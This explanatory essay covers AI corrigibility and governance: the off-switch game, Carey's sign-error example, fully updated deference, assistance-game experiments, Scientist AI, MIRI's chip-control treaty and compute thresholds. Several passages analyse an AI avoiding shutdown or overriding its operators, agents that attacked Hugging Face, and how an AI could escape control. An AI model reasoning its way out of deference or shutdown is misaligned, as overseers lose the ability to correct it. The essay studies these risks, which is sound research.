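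| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1.5% |
| 99.9% | 9.975 | 9.99 | 9.5 | 0.15% |

If a person errs 5% of the time, the machine stops deferring to them once it is about 97% sure. Sometimes people would want this. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

The size of the possible loss also matters. If the bad outcome were worth −1,500 instead of −15, acting at 99% confidence would be worth −5.1, and deferring to the same fallible person would be worth about 8.7. A machine that accounts for disasters will therefore keep deferring at confidence levels where one that accounts only for small losses would not.

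Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off between the machine's uncertainty and the person's errors in a more realistic model, where people make more mistakes when less is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on five statistics.

### A machine that has learned enough

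At 99% confidence, the machine in the table overrides a person who errs 5% of the time. If its confidence is justified, people gain only about 0.35 on average from the override. But if the true probability is 70%, acting is worth 2.5 on average, while deferring would have been worth 6.4. The scheme protects people least when the machine is confident and wrong, which is when they most need an off switch.

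Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this problem will get worse as machines get better at learning. In the off-switch game, the person's decision about the switch is the machine's only source of information. A more capable machine could instead avoid being switched off, learn everything it can about what people want, and act on that, as Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes.

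If the machine's own conclusion is wrong with probability *d*, this option is worth 7 − 11.5*d* in the example. Deferring is worth 7 − 11.5*e*, so the machine does better by keeping control if it expects to judge people's wishes more accurately than they operate the switch. Even before it has learned anything, the prospect of learning later gives it a reason to avoid being switched off.

This would be fine if the machine ended up with the right answer, but the range of preferences it considers may leave out the true ones. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color and is unsure only about the color. It would try to learn which color people prefer, but nothing it learned about color would make it reconsider the paperclips.

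The machine defers to people because it expects their behavior to reflect what they want. If it does, the machine can learn what they want by watching them, so making their wishes impossible to learn would also remove the machine's reason to defer.

Carey (2017), whose research MIRI supported, showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how one programming error can have this effect. In his game, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on the person's preferences. The programmers enter these values correctly in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, they make a sign error, so the machine calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

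Both of those numbers are greater than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person says. An order to stop may lead it to conclude that it is in the second case, which only raises its estimate to 54. The sign error and the bad case coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can raise it by at most 1.9, so the expected value is negative however the person plays.

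Carey then changed the game so that the machine obeys a shutdown order without calculating whether obedience is worthwhile. The person can now order the safe action and shut the machine down if it does something else. The payoff is 1 when the machine works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. Carey concluded that safety should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, because verifying a machine's whole account of human preferences is much harder.

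But the automatic switch fails if the machine can avoid the situations in which people can use it. Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't reliably solve this. If the reward is large, the machine shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward matches what the machine would lose by shutting down, the outcome depends on small details, such as whether it could use the switch's parts for something else.

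### Replies to the objections

A common reply is that a machine that has learned what people want no longer needs correcting, so it doesn't matter if it stops deferring. This is reasonable, but it gives up part of what made objective uncertainty appealing, which was that it seemed to protect people even if the designers had made a mistake about human values. It protects only against mistakes the machine can recognize, so the preferences the machine considers possible must include something close to the true ones.

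Designers can make that range very wide. This helps because a machine that considers many different preferences possible has more to gain from people who know which are right. Carey replies that no computer can reason about every possible set of values, so engineers will have to use approximations, which can have their own errors.

Another option is to make the machine less confident about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. In their simulations, the machine was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. An overconfident machine is hard to correct, but because too much doubt keeps a machine from getting much done, they recommend making its uncertainty accurate rather than as high as possible.

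A more recent reply, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), concerns how machines interpret people. In it, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. They have already stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

The person wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. A robot that interprets people literally treats this move as certain if the person wants the first shape and 50% likely if they want the second. If its initial probability for the first shape is *b*, its updated probability is 2*b* ÷ (1 + *b*). Starting from 25%, it reaches only 40%, so it puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, the person can't prevent this.

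Lazarski and Fisac's robot instead treats the move as a signal. Someone who wanted the second shape could have made that clear by putting the block on top, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. If people choose their moves this carefully, they can correct the robot whatever it believed at the start, without giving anything up.

The proof covers a limited class of games, and its example uses two shapes. The result also depends on people following the convention. Someone who wanted the second shape but casually put a block at the side would get the first. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have raised this concern, and reply that their robot is still more responsive to people than one that reads them literally.

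### Experiments in Minecraft and with language models

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues, a Berkeley group that includes Russell, built a version in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan the assistant can't see. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each wrong block.

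A standard reinforcement learning method failed because the assistant learned that its blocks were usually wrong, so it built almost nothing. In AssistanceZero, the group's own method, one part of a neural network predicts which block belongs in each place, and another predicts what the person will do next. The program then decides how to act by using both predictions to search through possible futures.

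In simulations, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that learned by imitating a human expert, as language models do in the first stage of post-training, built 3% and saved only four actions. Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that when someone corrected it by breaking one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the other misplaced blocks itself.

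The project also produced a small King Midas problem. To help the failing method, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks. They noted that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. For coding, the hidden task could be to pass tests that the simulated user can't see, so the assistant would have a reason to fix bugs the user hadn't noticed. However, a judge or tests would still be a proxy for what people want.

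Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied the theory to existing language models without retraining them. Their program, REVOIR, decides whether to ask a question as follows:

1. A language model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. The program estimates how well it would do by acting now.
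3. It simulates the user's possible answers to a question, and estimates how well it would do after each one.
4. It asks only if the expected improvement is worth more than the user's time.

In the off-switch example, if the machine is 70% confident and the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, asking is worthwhile when the burden on the user is less than 3.9. At 99% confidence, asking isn't worthwhile even if it places no burden on the user.

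The researchers tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelet for someone with unstated preferences about milk or the order of serving. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Asking at every opportunity also did about six percentage points worse than REVOIR. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked for clarification less often when users could easily correct its answer afterward.

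Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions when the researchers let them reason for longer, apparently because the models used the extra effort to improve their answers rather than to consider whether they had understood the request. More capability evidently doesn't produce this kind of caution by itself.

These experiments are good evidence that uncertainty about objectives makes assistants more helpful, but they provide much less evidence about safety. The users in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests were language models, and even the best version missed about four preferences in ten. Neither project gave the assistant an off switch or a reason to resist correction, so Carey's and Yudkowsky's objections remain untested at this scale.

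*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) avoids the difficulty of inferring goals by training a coding assistant to write only the predictable parts of a program and leave the design decisions to the person. Because the assistant doesn't infer what someone ultimately wants, it can't be confidently wrong about it, but it also can't notice when a decision would defeat the person's purpose.

### A predictor without goals

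Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, testified to senators beside Russell in July 2023. He said an AI system's potential for harm depends partly on its "scope of action", meaning what it can affect directly or through people. He asked for licenses, much more safety research, and secure laboratories under international oversight to develop defenses against rogue AI.

Bengio has since concluded that the main problem is agency itself. A machine that pursues goals in the world may come to protect itself or deceive people, whether its goal is fixed or uncertain. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues therefore propose Scientist AI, which would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

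The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference system uses the theories to answer questions. The system doesn't pick one theory and trust it. It averages over them:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose an AI agent wants to run a command on a hospital's network, and people ask the Scientist AI how likely the command is to cause serious harm. Under one theory, which has an 80% probability of being right, the risk is 0.1%. Under another, which has a 20% probability, the risk is 10%. The weighted average is about 2.1%, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 1% would stop the command, even though the risk is below that limit under the more likely theory.

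Bengio and his colleagues also want to use Scientist AI for scientific research and to help people build more intelligent systems safely. LeCun's design also has a world model, but unlike Scientist AI, it includes a planner that uses the model to choose actions.

It is less clear that a predictor would stay free of goals, because predictions can change what happens. If a widely trusted system predicts that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system scored on whether its forecasts come true could learn to favor self-fulfilling ones. It would then be steering events, even though its designers intended it only to predict them.

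The proposal includes two precautions against this. The developers would fix the training objective so that it doesn't depend on the system's interactions with the world, which means causing an event can't improve the system's score. They could also restrict the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody ever saw the answer. Influencing the bank's customers wouldn't help the system answer that question correctly. Both precautions address a real mechanism that engineers can describe precisely, which is a strength of the approach. The precautions reduce the risk but don't rule out goals emerging in some other way during training.

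People could also supply the missing goals. A program could query the predictor for the action most likely to make a company money, carry it out, and repeat. The combination would be an agent, much as scaffolding turns a language model into one today. Bengio's plan therefore also depends on the people who control such a system not using it this way, or on someone stopping them. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build agents, which is presumably why one of the system's intended uses is as a guardrail on other people's agents.

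Such a guardrail could work alongside an assistance game. It would help against the faulty machine in Carey's example, because a separate system without the sign error could predict the loss of 50. The guardrail would not help if both systems had learned from the same mistaken data.

### Proof before release

Russell didn't ask Congress to require assistance games, because he thought the technology was far from ready. He said nuclear regulators can approve a standard reactor design with reasonably well-established safety properties, but AI had no such design. He thought existing safety training was highly porous, and said a reactor built to the same standard would leak constantly and explode frequently.

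He wanted the law to put the burden of proof on companies instead. Providers of aircraft, medicines and even sandwiches must show that their products meet safety criteria before selling them, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently. If a company couldn't show that its system was safe, "so be it". He denied that this would sacrifice innovation for safety, since an AI system that harms people is not good AI.

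This conclusion follows from Russell's diagnosis. If nobody can read a language model's goals, good behavior in tests doesn't show how the model will behave in a new situation, and a company that waits for evidence of harm may act too late. Marcus also wanted proof before release, but because he expected frequent errors, which testing can measure, at least for narrow uses. Addressing Russell's worry would take something closer to mathematical proof. He hoped that "provably safe" systems would eventually exist and that governments would then require them.

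Such proofs would still depend on their assumptions. The off-switch theorem is correct, but it applies only to a machine whose beliefs about people are sound. Carey's example meets every condition except that one. A regulator who accepted the theorem as evidence would also have to check the machine's beliefs, which is much harder than checking the mathematics.

Russell admitted in 2023 that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit exactly the systems that threaten humanity's existence. He therefore proposed minimum rules for how systems behave, which he called necessary but not sufficient for safety. Under these rules, a system that copied itself, broke into other computers, defamed real people or helped terrorists make biological weapons would have to come off the market. He expected the rules to force developers to learn how to predict and control their systems, and he rejected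 the excuse that this was too difficult.

Russell also wanted providers to include a working kill switch that could stop a system and all its copies, and to use it if the system replicated itself or broke into other computers. This is close to the automatic shutdown that Carey recommended, and it doesn't rely on the machine deciding that deference is worthwhile. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face would have met the condition for shutdown. But Russell listed the kill switch as a requirement for deploying a system, so, like Ng's rules for applications, it would not have covered agents still in testing.

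These designs would not stop someone from deliberately building a dangerous system without them, so Russell also proposed safety checks in the hardware that runs AI.

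## Objectives nobody can set or check: limits on computing power

Russell's hardware checks work only if someone can tell safe software from dangerous software. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks nobody can yet do this for AI that is more capable than people, so it wants governments to stop anyone from building such AI. MIRI, founded in 2000, at first concentrated on technical research. According to Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it began to shift toward policy and public communication in mid-2023.

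### Why MIRI wants a halt

Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, made the case to the senators who also heard from Andrew Ng that December. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made it at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turned it into a draft treaty. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

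1. Companies will probably soon be able to build AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, and progress won't stop at the human level.
2. Engineers don't design such systems part by part. They design a training process, which sets billions or trillions of numbers that nobody understands. MIRI calls this growing an AI.
3. Developers therefore can't choose a system's goals, or check which goals it has.
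4. A system far more capable than people, with goals that don't include their survival, would escape their control and probably kill everyone, either deliberately or as a side effect.
5. Developers are not on course to solve this problem in time. Bourgon thought it might take several generations of research.
6. All countries must therefore stop developing such systems until there is a broad scientific consensus that it is safe to continue.
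7. Governments can enforce this through chips, because training advanced AI takes thousands of specialized chips that very few companies can make.

Steps 2 and 3 are the diagnosis. Bourgon said the systems of 2023 posed no existential threat, so the case for a halt depends on the premises about what the same methods will produce later.

Yudkowsky and Soares use food to illustrate the problem with goals. Evolution favored people who ate energy-rich food, and people developed a taste for sweetness as a result. They later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Similarly, training that rewards an AI for helping people could leave it wanting something else that went along with helping during training. The difference might not show until the AI had new options.

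Critics reject different steps in the argument for these limits. Yann LeCun denies that today's methods will lead to superhuman AI, so he thinks we can learn little about superhuman AI from their faults. Russell and Yoshua Bengio largely accept what MIRI says about current systems, but they hope AI could instead be designed to be uncertain of its goals or to have none. Ng thinks AI is extremely unlikely to escape control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject the claim that it would, and they doubt that governments could keep restrictions in place for long.

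Some AI companies reject the pessimism about research and hope that AI itself will speed up work on alignment, which means giving AI systems the goals people want them to have. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and that people couldn't trust more capable ones to help. They think this plan might work if companies were far more careful than they are now, but they consider relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

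The draft treaty's case for a halt requires less confidence than the book's. It holds that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be enough, because regulators of nuclear power and other industries act on risks hundreds of times smaller. This makes the argument easier to accept, but it also makes the downsides of a halt more important. If there is a 90% chance that things would go well, a halt lasting decades would probably delay new medicines and other benefits unnecessarily. Scher and colleagues admit that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to prepare for a much longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

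### How governments would control chips

Bourgon asked Congress for a registry of advanced AI chips that would record each chip's location, owner, purpose and the size of its cluster. Scher and colleagues' draft goes further by requiring countries to declare, within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have to update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a lower limit of eight chips in their book.

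Export controls keep chips and chipmaking machines out of countries that haven't joined. These controls can work because there are few suppliers. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Clusters above the limit would have to be in monitored data centers. Companies could still own the chips and run existing models on them, while inspectors checked that nobody used them for forbidden training. Before a medium-sized training run, the developer would submit its code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run on site. They would also check that the run used only techniques from an approved list. The treaty's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

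Training thresholds define which runs need approval and which are illegal. The draft requires monitoring above 10²² FLOP and bans training above 10²⁴. It also bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training of existing models, because many of them are publicly available and nobody can recall them.

Inspectors would have trouble finding small clusters. Scher and colleagues think a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find from its size and power use, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and say that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. By their figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so 100 would take about four months. A hidden cluster of that size could break the ban before anyone noticed, although with 2025 methods its model would be somewhat behind the best of that year. The draft relies on sales records, whistleblowers and short-notice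 inspections to catch such clusters.

Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks on a facility developing superintelligence. The draft also applies these measures to countries that never signed, since a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

No government has adopted anything like this, and Scher and colleagues say the political will doesn't exist yet. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the EU supports a plan for an international body to monitor AI safety, which Finland, Norway and 20 other countries have signed. But the US and China would have to lead the treaty, and President Trump has called AI's existential risks a "hoax". MIRI says political will can appear suddenly after a crisis, and suggests starting with smaller steps, such as the US and China telling each other about major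 training runs.

### How much computing power a training run uses

Developers can estimate a run's computing power before they start, using a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

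Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the figures Meta gave for Llama 3 70B in 2024. Its training compute is

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, this run would take 16 H100s more than 12 years and 10,000 H100s about a week. The table compares the run with the limits in MIRI's draft, the EU's AI Act and a California law, SB 53.

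| Limit in FLOP | Source | What happens above it | Size of the example run | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI's draft | Inspectors must approve and can monitor the run | 630 times the limit | Proposal |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft | Training is illegal | 6.3 times the limit | Proposal |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Developers have extra safety duties | 63% of the limit | In force |
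| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | Developers must publish and report information | 6.3% of the limit | In force |

MIRI's draft would prohibit some models that are too small to trigger the EU's extra duties. The limits are so far apart because MIRI wants to stop training before it becomes dangerous, while the EU and California want to know which developers to watch.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore treated as a possible source of systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if its abilities or impact are equivalent. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or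 €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The EU has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, many of which it postponed to December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

California's law covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

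### Chips that check software

Under MIRI's plan, officials would control how much computing power anyone can use for training. Russell instead wants chips that run only software that comes with a proof of its safety, and people could use as much computing power as they liked.

His 2023 testimony refers to an existing technique, proof-carrying code. The software producer writes a program and a formal proof that the program has certain properties. Before running the program, the user's computer checks each step of the proof. Checking a proof is quick even though finding one can be very hard, much as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving it. The user doesn't have to trust the producer, because a false proof fails the check.

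Russell described this as a switch from machines that run anything not known to be malicious to machines that run only what is known to be safe. He thought it could make licensing authorities unnecessary, because the proof would serve the same purpose. He also proposed checking for an authorized producer's signature, but that would be only a first step, because a signature doesn't show that the program is safe.

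Computer scientists have used proof-carrying code for narrow properties, such as showing that a program won't read memory it isn't allowed to read. Nobody knows how to state "this language model won't harm people" in a form that a chip could check, let alone prove it. If MIRI's diagnosis is right, a chip with a strict version of Russell's check would reject every powerful model today, which would be much like a halt. Unlike a halt, though, it would let a developer who found a proof start again without waiting for governments to agree.

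Both plans rely on there being few chip manufacturers, and neither works well with chips people already own. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring features to take two to five more years to develop, so their draft calls for moving existing chips to places inspectors can visit.

### Horsepower, small models and false alarms

Ng objected to regulating models by their size and compared them to motors. A 100-horsepower motor suits an electric car and a 2-horsepower one a blender, but either could go into a dangerous medical device or an armed drone, so Ng concluded that governments should regulate medical devices and weapons instead of motors. Likewise, a small model can give bad medical advice as easily as a large one.

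This is a good argument about harm that depends on how people use a model, but it doesn't address MIRI's worry about what a system might do on its own. A motor can't act against its owner, and a larger one only does more of the same work, whereas more training has given language models abilities that nobody planned. Governments also sometimes use horsepower to sort risks. For example, American pilots need additional training to fly an airplane with an engine of more than 200 horsepower. That rule applies to a specific use, as Ng would want, but it shows that a crude measure can be useful.

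Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made a more technical objection in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because newer small models often outperform older large ones. Two of her examples are Falcon 180B (2023) and Llama 3 8B (2024). Falcon, with 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Llama, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth as much, yet did better on standard tests. MIRI's limit would have banned Falcon and allowed Llama under supervision.

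Hooker recommended that governments adjust any threshold as models change and combine it with other measures of risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds but accepted much of this criticism. They argued that computing power is a good first filter because developers know it before training, outsiders can verify it, and it still roughly tracks a model's ability. They said regulators should use it to choose which models to examine more closely, then decide what to do about those models based on what the examination finds.

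That is a convincing defense of the EU's threshold. If a harmless model exceeds it, the developer loses some time and money on evaluations, and the Commission can designate dangerous models that fall below it. The defense is weaker for MIRI's ban, which forbids training even a harmless model above the limit unless the technical body grants an exception. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They would rather ban some harmless models than allow one that kills everyone, so their reply depends on how likely they think such a model is.

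### Better methods and longer thinking

Even a limit that is right today may not stay right. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would then take

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

after four years, and less than 10²² a few months later. It would have gone from illegal to exempt from monitoring, and 16 H100s could train it in about a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is estimated to have saved about two years' worth of progress at once.

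MIRI therefore proposes restricting research as well. The draft would ban or supervise work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, while allowing narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues compare these restrictions to the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons research, and think they are feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because otherwise governments would eventually have to monitor home computers.

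This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that restrictions would have to keep getting harsher. Governments would have to track researchers as well as chips, and could abuse that power. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a far greater danger to freedom. But that comparison matters only if someone is likely to build one soon, so a person who agrees with LeCun would see harm in the surveillance and no benefit.

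Governments that use thresholds as a filter have tended to consider raising them rather than lowering them. MIRI estimates that about 30 models had passed the EU's limit by 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pushing for a higher limit to spare local companies. Bengio supported revising the limit and letting developers argue that their model was an exception. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and Bertuzzi expected dozens of models to pass the limit within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). California officials must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update their state's definition.

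A limit meant to cover only the most advanced models should rise as companies train larger ones, while a limit meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger should fall as methods improve. A regulator who raises the limit to avoid burdening small companies assumes that the models that were previously the most advanced are safe enough for anyone to train.

Computing power also matters after training. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its limit, but none of the thresholds counts the computing power a model uses to answer questions. A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 2 × 70 × 10⁹, or 1.4 × 10¹¹, FLOP per token. If it uses 100,000 tokens on a problem instead of 1,000, it uses 100 times as much computing power and may solve a much harder problem. Its training total remains 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its legal status doesn't change.

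Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They think their draft would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon, before anyone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or do much of AI research. Once such a model existed, governments would also have to control how people run existing models, which would be more intrusive. The monitored data centers would help, but not with models small enough to run on a few chips at home.

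### Chip controls and data center bans for other reasons

People can want the same controls without sharing MIRI's diagnosis. Some might support a halt because, as Scher and colleagues point out, it would also reduce misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Gary Marcus wants a pause because he considers AI too unreliable.

The US government has used export controls mainly to stay ahead of China. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The next month, the government restricted sales of AI chips to China. This policy uses one of MIRI's tools for nearly the opposite purpose, to help American companies win the race that MIRI wants to end. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead.

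The two purposes also lead to different decisions. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for 25% of the revenue. Someone who wants an American advantage can defend this as a way to make money and keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Someone who fears that any superintelligence would kill everyone would oppose selling chips to a country outside a treaty, whatever the share of the revenue.

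Many Americans oppose data centers because of their effects on the neighborhood, including how much power and water they use. In November 2026, some communities voted on ballot measures to restrict them. These complaints would be just as valid for data centers that don't run AI.

Such votes can slow construction, but they are a poor substitute for a treaty. A company that loses a vote can build in another town or country, where its chips may be harder to monitor. Voters might also welcome a data center that ran on clean power, used little water and lowered their taxes, even if its owner used it to train the most powerful model in the world.

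## Which of the missing abilities have arrived, and who changed their mind

MIRI's case for a halt and Yann LeCun's case against one both depend on what AI systems will be able to do in the next few years. A treaty would impose a heavy burden and prevent little if today's gaps last, and a rule written around those gaps will soon be out of date if they are closing. Most predictions about AI are too vague to check, but several critics have named particular abilities, and their statements are now old enough to compare with what happened.

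### What critics said was missing

In July 2023 Russell wrote that language models had no memory beyond the text in front of them, couldn't deliberate for long before answering, and had difficulty making complex plans. They also couldn't add long numbers correctly, despite millions of examples in their training data. He doubted that they had a consistent world model, partly because ChatGPT had said that an elephant is bigger than a cat and then that neither is bigger than the other.

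Models had trouble with addition partly because they lacked deliberation. A network passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it outputs the next piece of text, so it can do only a fixed amount of work for each piece. The first digit of a sum can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added, but a model that answers at once has to write the first digit first. For example, 4,999,998 + 1 is 4,999,999, but 4,999,999 + 1 is 5,000,000.

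Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, write out intermediate steps before they answer. The network runs again for each piece of text it writes, and later runs can use the earlier steps. Such a model can add numbers column by column from the right, or write a short program to do the sum. Memory has improved less clearly. Agents save notes and reread them later, but this is a limited form of the cumulative learning that Russell also wanted.

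In January 2022, LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. By 2023, language models were answering such questions correctly. His example was a bad one, but a model's correct answer about a table doesn't show that a robot could clear the table.

In May 2022 Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet and listed five things he thought AI wouldn't do by 2029. They included cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning any proof written in ordinary mathematical prose into a form a computer can check.

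Other researchers shared the general doubt. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Their prediction is hard to score because people can disagree about whether the reinforcement learning behind recent progress counts as a current approach.

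Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in their 2025 essay that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. But according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points per question.

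| Claim | Who and when | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory beyond the current text | Russell, 2023 | Partly out of date: agents keep notes |
| No long deliberation | Russell, 2023 | Out of date |
| Difficulty with complex plans | Russell, 2023 | Out of date for software and mathematics, less so for open-ended research |
| Can't add long numbers | Russell, 2023 | Out of date |
| No consistent world model | Russell, 2023 | Unsettled, especially for the physical world |
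| Text can't teach a model what happens when a table moves | LeCun, 2022 | Wrong, at least for answers in words |
| No converting of arbitrary proofs by 2029 | Marcus, 2022 | Not yet due, but looks weak |
| No competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen by 2029 | Marcus, 2022 | Not yet due, and looks strong |
| Scaling current approaches is unlikely to be enough | AAAI survey, 2025 | Unsettled |
| No meaningful lead over trained forecasters | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Still holds, narrowly |

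### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has produced the clearest evidence against the idea that language models can only adapt what they have read. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from one well-understood set of exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is 1/2. The positions of these zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

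On August 10, 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) called asking Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis an unreasonable challenge. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a complete proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the million-dollar Millennium problems by the end of the year.

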